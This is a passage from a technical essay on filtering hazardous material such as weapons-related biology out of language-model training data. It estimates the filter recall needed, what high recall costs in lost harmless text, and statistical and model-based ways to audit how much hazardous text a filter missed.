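| French in GPT-2's web pages | 0.025% | 99.92% |
| Weapons-related biology in O'Brien and colleagues' web pages | 0.94% of documents | 99.998% |
| The same subject in their last training stage | 2.02% of documents | 99.999% |
| Biology in Wikipedia, from Shilov and colleagues | 3.7% | 99.9995% |
| Medicine in educational web pages, from Rathi and Radford | At least 9% | 99.9998% |

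The figures for weapons-related biology are the shares of documents that O'Brien and colleagues' looser filter removed. They include harmless documents that the classifier flagged by mistake and exclude hazardous ones that it missed. The share doubled in the last stage, which contained more academic text. A developer who estimates prevalence from web pages alone will set the recall target too low for a stage like this.

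The medical figure combines two of Rathi and Radford's results. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, and only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. The documents were educational web pages, and ordinary web pages probably contain less medical text.

No filter is likely to reach a recall of 99.998%, but the experiment on hazardous biology suggests it may not need to. At a prevalence of 0.94%, the same formula would have required a recall of 99.94% in O'Brien and colleagues' first stage of training, yet their word list worked with a recall of about 98%. The French threshold is probably too low for specialised facts, at least in models of that size.

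Text that would help someone build a weapon is surely much rarer than biology text in general. The worked cases use 0.001% and 0.01% to represent such a narrow target, but these values are assumptions that no published count supports.

### How close published filters come

O'Brien and colleagues' word list just meets the baseline target of 98% recall. It leaves ten times as much text as a target of 99.8% would allow, and 100 times as much as a target of 99.98% would allow.

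Most published classifiers do worse at the thresholds their developers chose. Rathi and Radford's document classifier had an F1 score of 0.941. If its precision and recall were equal, it missed about 6% of medical documents, three times the miss rate allowed in the baseline. But they set the threshold to maximise F1, and a lower one would catch more.

Recall by documents can also hide a much lower recall by tokens. Rathi and Radford's token classifier found that 37% of documents were more than a tenth medical, but their document classifier flagged only 18%. At least 19% of documents therefore stayed in the corpus even though more than a tenth of their tokens were medical. If documents have the same average length, the filter removed medical tokens amounting to 9% of the corpus and left at least 1.9%:

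9 ÷ (9 + 1.9) ≈ 83%

The document filter's recall by tokens was therefore at most about 83%, despite its high F1 score. Many of the tokens it left in may come from passing mentions that teach little, but the formula counts them fully unless the developer gives them a low weight.

A narrow target has a lower prevalence but is harder to classify. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts medical web pages into categories such as clinical cases, treatment guidelines and medical devices. In five of its categories, recall ranged from 54% to 74% and precision from 65% to 76%. Many of its mistakes probably put a page in the wrong medical category, which would not matter to a developer removing all of medicine. But a developer who used the classifier to remove only clinical cases would miss 38% of them. Developers who want to remove dangerous virology and keep ordinary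 virology have a similar problem.

Combining filters could help if they miss different pages. If two filters each miss 2% of the target domain and their mistakes are unrelated, removing everything that either one flags would miss only 0.04%. Real filters tend to miss the same pages, so a combination will usually miss more than that. Chen and colleagues added a search for named substances and agents to their classifier, and removed a document if either method flagged it. This did not consistently improve the balance between safety and usefulness, and they suggest that the classifier was already catching much of what the search found.

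### What high recall costs

A filter with higher recall usually removes more harmless text. The amount depends on precision:

harmless tokens removed = N × p × recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

The table shows the cost of 99.8% recall when the target domain makes up 0.01% of 15 trillion tokens.

| Precision | Harmless tokens removed | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 1.9 billion | 0.01% |
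| 10% | 13 billion | 0.09% |
| 1% | 148 billion | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1.5 trillion | 10% |

When a subject is this rare, a developer can use a filter that removes 99 harmless tokens for every hazardous one and still lose little of the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues' word list had a precision of 44% on one test set, but its precision would be close to the bottom row's on a real corpus with so little hazardous text.

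When a subject is common, even a filter with good precision removes a lot of harmless text. Removing the documents that Rathi and Radford's classifier flagged would discard harmless text amounting to about 9% of the corpus. To keep that loss to 1% of the corpus, a filter would need a precision of about 90% if the domain makes up 9% of the corpus, but only 1% if the domain makes up 0.01%.

The share of the whole corpus lost also understates the damage to related subjects. Most of the text a biology filter removes by mistake is probably about biology. If biology made up 3.7% of the corpus, as it does in Wikipedia, and all the harmless text removed came from it, losing 1% of the corpus would remove 27% of the biology. A large model might still learn the subject from the rest, but a developer selling a model to scientists would want to test that first.

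None of these teams reported precision at a recall of 99.8% or higher, so nobody can yet say which row of the table a real filter would fall in.

### Which inputs matter most

This table changes one input at a time from the baseline, which requires 98% recall.

| Input | Baseline value | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus size (*N*) | 15 trillion tokens | 10 trillion: 97% | 30 trillion: 99% |
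| Prevalence (*p*) | 0.001% | 0.0001%: 80% | 0.01%: 99.8% |
| Competence threshold (*T*) | 3 million tokens | 30 million: 80% | 300,000: 99.8% |
| Passes, at full value (*e*) | 1 | None | 4: 99.5% |
| Help from related subjects (*R*) | None | None | 2 million tokens: 99.3% |
| Weight for the kind of text (*w*) | 1 | 0.1: 80% | 10: 99.8% |

Developers know the size of their corpus and how often they repeat it, so those two inputs add little uncertainty. Prevalence could plausibly be from 0.001% to nearly 1%, depending on how broadly the developer defines the domain, but checking a sample of the corpus can narrow that range. The help from related subjects makes little difference until it comes close to the threshold, and then it matters more than any other input. At 2.9 million tokens, it would raise the baseline recall target to 99.93%.

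The competence threshold is the least certain input. Estimates from the language experiments range from about 1 million to about 6 billion tokens, partly depending on how much competence the developer allows. They vary widely even for basic translation. GPT-2 learned a little French from 3 million tokens, while Qorib and colleagues' model learned almost no Chinese from more than 200 million. A threshold of 1 million tokens would raise the baseline recall target to 99.3%. With a threshold of 200 million, the developer would need no filter, because the unfiltered corpus contains only 150 million tokens from the target domain.

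## Checking how much a filter missed

A developer who needs a recall of 98% or 99.8% also has to check whether the filter achieves it. This is hard because the missed text is scattered among billions of documents that the filter let through. Reading the documents the filter removed is much easier, but Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) proved in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that this can't show whether the filter reached the required recall. The removed documents would look the same even if every document that got through were hazardous.

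### Reading a random sample

The most direct check is to read a random sample of the documents that got through. If a share *s* of them belongs to the target domain, the chance that a sample of *n* documents contains none of it is (1 − s)^n. This chance is below 5% whenever *s* is larger than:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

A developer who reads 300 documents and finds nothing can be 95% confident that the true share is at most about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

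Much larger samples are necessary when the subject is rare. In the baseline case from the recall calculations, the target domain makes up 0.001% of the corpus and the filter can miss 2% of it. If documents have similar lengths, confirming this takes:

3 ÷ (0.00001 × 0.02) = 15 million documents

At a minute per document, that would take about 125 years of full-time work. A filter that barely meets the target would usually fail the test, because a sample this size would contain three missed documents on average. Even a filter with 99.8% recall would fail about a quarter of the time. If the sample contained one hazardous document, the developer would have to read about 24 million documents to support the same claim.

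A recall target is easier to check for a common domain. For a domain that makes up 0.94% of the corpus, 16,000 clean documents would be enough to confirm 98% recall. But in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the missing 2% would be 2.8 billion tokens. To confirm that no more than 3 million tokens remain, the developer would have to read 15 million documents, however common the domain is.

A more ingenious way of choosing documents can't reduce this number by much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that an audit has to read a minimum number of documents on average, even if it uses each label to decide what to read next:

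documents read ≥ (1 − β − δ) × documents that got through ÷ missed documents to rule out

Here δ is the chance of approving a filter that missed too much, and β is the chance of failing to approve one that missed nothing. With both at 5%, the minimum in the baseline case is about 4.5 million. The result holds wherever the missed documents are, so an audit can go below this minimum only by making assumptions about where they are.

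A language model could do most of the reading. If it recognises at least 90% of hazardous documents, the developer can divide the upper bound by 0.9 to compensate, which raises the required sample to about 17 million documents. If it also wrongly flags one harmless document in 10,000, experts would have to check about 1,700 documents, which is manageable. But the model has to recognise at least 90% of the hazardous documents that the filter missed, and these are probably the hardest to recognise.

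### Lessons from legal document review

Lawyers have a similar problem when they use software to find the documents they must give to the other side in a lawsuit. They often estimate recall from a sample, but a single estimate can be too high or too low by chance, as Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021), estimating recall to within five percentage points takes a sample with about 385 relevant documents. That means labelling about 38,500 documents if 1% of the collection is relevant, and about 38.5 million if 0.001% is.

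Some legal teams instead estimate elusion, the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. A sample of 2,399 documents estimates this to within two percentage points, and Yang and colleagues describe the field's "odd fixation" on that number. Such a sample is too small to detect a rare hazard reliably. If 0.001% of the documents in a corpus were hazardous and the developer used no filter, the sample would contain no hazardous documents 98% of the time.

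In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) criticise vendors for reporting the recall of only one step of a multi-step process. If a keyword search finds 70% of the relevant documents, software finds 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 75% of the ones the software found, the overall recall is 42%. Recall multiplies in the same way for a filter that removes a document only if both a word list and a classifier flag it. If O'Brien and colleagues' word list caught 98% of hazardous documents and their classifier confirmed 95% of those, the combined recall would be 93%.

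Experts also disagree about what is relevant. Grossman and Cormack estimate that if one expert reviewed a whole collection and a second expert graded the result, the first would score about 65% on both recall and precision. Hazardous biology may be easier to define than relevance to a lawsuit, but a measured recall of 99.8% means little if the experts disagree about more than 0.2% of the hazardous documents. Grossman and Cormack also recommend that reviewers not know how the software classified a document, because knowing can influence their judgement.

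Reusing the same sample also gives misleading results. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) studied the common practice of checking recall on one sample after each batch of documents and stopping as soon as the estimate reaches the target. In a simple example with a target of 50% and a sample of ten relevant documents, the true recall at the stopping point averages about 45%. This shortfall can matter because courts have penalised parties for missing the recall they had promised.

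A developer who adjusts a filter until the audit sample looks clean makes the same mistake. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require a new sample after each redesign. A developer can avoid drawing new samples by choosing a series of thresholds in advance and testing them in order, starting with the one that removes the most text. The developer stops when a threshold fails and uses the last one that passed.

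### Reading more near the threshold

Missed documents probably tend to score just below the filter's threshold, so a developer can find more of them by sampling more documents from that range. The developer then weights each document by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that the uneven sampling doesn't skew the estimate. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, tested a version that updates these chances as labels come in. In one task, evaluating software that matches records from two databases, only about one pair in 1,000 was a true match. Ordinary random sampling had at least ten times the squared error of their method there with the same number of labels.

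The method is weakest for documents with very low scores, which make up most of the corpus. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains about 12 billion documents if their average length is the same as in O'Brien and colleagues' corpus. If nearly all of them have low scores and the developer reads 100,000 of these, a single hazardous document in the sample represents about 120,000 others, as many as the whole target domain contains in the baseline case. If the sample contains no hazardous documents, the upper limit from the rule of three is still 360,000. The method gives good estimates when the scores are reliable, but the developer can't use it to confirm their reliability.

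Some filters don't even produce a score for most documents, such as the 92% that O'Brien and colleagues' word list let through.

### Planting known documents

A developer can also mix known hazardous documents into the corpus, run the filter, count how many it catches, and remove the ones it misses before training. This needs far fewer documents because the number required doesn't depend on how common hazardous documents are in the corpus. By the rule of three, catching all of 150 planted documents supports a recall of at least 98% with 95% confidence, and catching all of 1,500 supports at least 99.8%.

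These figures hold only if the planted documents resemble the hazardous text in the corpus. Legal teams ensure this by reading documents at random until they find ten relevant ones, hiding the labels from the software, and continuing the review until it has found all ten again. But at a prevalence of 0.001%, finding ten would require labeling about a million documents, and a filter that caught all ten could still miss 26% of the domain.

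Developers usually plant documents they already have, such as research papers or text written by a language model. Chen and colleagues found that the scorer that did best on their machine-written documents did not improve their filter.

Planting documents is still a good way to find a filter's faults. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest making several altered copies of each relevant document, using paraphrases, spelling variants or errors from scanning software, and counting the documents for which at least one copy gets past the filter. They stress that the result covers only the kinds of alteration tested. For example, a filter that catches every paraphrase may still miss translations.

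### Comparing two filters

Two filters can give an estimate of what both missed, without anyone reading the rest of the corpus. Suppose that filter A finds 9,000 hazardous documents, filter B finds 8,000, and 7,500 are on both lists, after experts have discarded the false alarms. B caught 7,500 of A's 9,000, or 83%. If B catches the same share of the documents that A missed, its 8,000 finds are 83% of the total:

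9,000 × 8,000 ÷ 7,500 = 9,600

Together the filters found 9,500 different documents, so their joint recall is about 99%. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces the method to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate numbers of migrating fish, and to Lincoln, who used it for waterfowl in 1930.

The estimate is too optimistic if the filters tend to miss the same documents. For example, another 2,000 hazardous documents in languages that neither filter can handle would leave the three counts unchanged but lower the true joint recall to 82%.

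Even a slight tendency for two lists to catch the same items can make the method underestimate how much was missed. In a simulation in *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021), one list caught 60% of the items on another list and 50% of the items missing from it, while a third list was independent of both. The three lists together missed 12.5% of all items, but the method estimated that they missed 4.6%.

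*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used two searches similar to a word list and a classifier. In a sample of 2,000 prediction markets, a keyword search found 49 relevant markets, a search by meaning found 56, and 30 were in both. With a small correction, these counts give an estimated total of 91 relevant markets, compared with the 75 actually found. The paper treats this estimate as a diagnostic rather than a true total, because both searches probably miss some of the same markets.

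More filters help only partly. Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, had five classifiers search for relevant papers separately. Their formula uses the number of papers found by exactly one classifier (*f₁*) and by exactly two (*f₂*):

papers missed by all = f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

In one example, the classifiers had found 92 papers, 40 of them once and 33 twice. The formula gives an estimate of 24 missing papers, and the true number was 28. When some documents are harder to find than others, the formula gives a lower bound on the total, so the recall calculated from it is an upper bound. The formula is therefore useful for showing that a filter is inadequate, but not that a filter is good enough.

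### Text that several checks miss together

These methods fail in similar ways because hazardous text that one filter misses is often hard for other filters and the people who check them to recognise. Unlike the random label errors in Rathi and Radford's experiment, these misses can leave almost all of one kind of text in the training data.

For example, a reviewer who skims a page about something else may miss a single hazardous paragraph as easily as the filter did. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues searched C4 for sentences from standard language tests and found word-for-word copies of about 5% of the statements in two sets of simple facts and 15% of a set of news summaries. They saw no sign that anyone had posted the tests online, so the sentences presumably came from ordinary pages. Counting paraphrases would raise these numbers.

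A filter can also miss text because of its language. A word list built from English papers would miss hazardous passages in the stray foreign-language text that Blevins and Zettlemoyer counted. It could also miss passages in text that counts as English. The largest single source in C4 was Google's patent website, and over a tenth of the patents came from offices that require another language. Google translates these patents by machine. Some of the older patents had also gone through scanning software, which misspells some words and drops others. A word list that looks for exact technical terms could miss a patent that describes a hazardous procedure in garbled or oddly translated words.

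C4 also contained about 34 million tokens from US military websites, which surprised Dodge and colleagues. That is 0.02% of the corpus, 20 times the prevalence of the target domain in the baseline case. A developer can find such concentrations by measuring how much text comes from each website. They can then check unexpected sources separately, because a random sample of the whole corpus would rarely include enough pages from any one source.

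The definition of the target domain can also be wrong. Experts may label a paper on growing a harmless virus as acceptable, although it teaches most of the techniques needed to grow a dangerous one. An audit that uses the same definition would not count the paper as a miss, so the filter's measured recall could be perfect even if the model still learned the skill.

### Testing a model instead of the documents

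A developer can estimate how much target text a filter missed, without labelling it, by measuring how much a model learns from it. The developer first trains small models on a reference corpus with as little of the target domain as possible, adding a different known amount of target text for each, and plots how well they learn the domain. Shilov and colleagues plotted an exposure curve like this for Spanish. The developer then trains a model of the same design on the filtered corpus and uses the curve to find the amount of target text that matches its result.

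Suppose a dose of 3 million tokens gives a loss of 3.42 and a dose of 10 million gives 3.30. If the model trained on the filtered corpus has a loss of 3.36, halfway between the two, that corresponds to a dose of about 5.5 million tokens on a logarithmic scale.

This check covers stray paragraphs, garbled patents and mislabelled papers, because anything that teaches the model about the domain lowers the loss. The result is an equivalent dose. If the known doses are research papers, 20 million leftover tokens of poor-quality text might have the same effect as 5 million tokens from papers, giving an equivalent dose of 5 million. This predicts competence better than a raw token count because it accounts for the kind of text.

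The small models have to train on as much text as the large one, because a 1% sample of the corpus would contain only about 1% of the leftover text. This is practical if the models are small enough. For the same text, a model with 100 million parameters needs about a thousandth of the computation of one with 100 billion, so ten runs would add about 1% to the large model's training computation. Some runs should repeat the same dose, since loss varies slightly by chance. The developer should also measure loss separately for each hazardous topic, because the average could look good even if the filter missed one topic completely.

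A harder problem is finding a clean reference corpus. If it contains the same hidden text as the filtered corpus, both models learn from that text and the estimated dose is too low. Chemists who can't obtain a clean sample use a method called standard addition, which could work here too. The developer adds known doses of domain text to the filtered corpus and measures how much they lower the loss. Suppose loss falls by 0.1 for every tenfold increase in the total dose, and adding 3 million tokens lowers it by 0.03. A fall of 0.03 means the total dose roughly doubled, so the filtered corpus must already have contained the equivalent of about 3 million tokens. This works only if the developer knows how loss changes with dose, and that relationship may be different at very low doses.

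Transfer from related subjects also lowers the loss. If the reference corpus contains the same related text as the filtered one, this effect largely cancels out and the estimate mostly reflects leftover text. Otherwise, the estimate combines leftover text with transfer, as standard addition also does, and even a perfect filter could appear to have left millions of tokens. For example, a curve for Maiwald and colleagues' largest filtered protein model would have indicated substantial exposure to viruses, but nearly all of that apparent exposure would have been transfer from other proteins.

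The combined figure better indicates whether a model is near a competence threshold, because the model can use what it learned from either source. But a developer who wants to reduce that figure needs the separate estimate for each source to choose between raising the filter's recall and widening the filter to related subjects.
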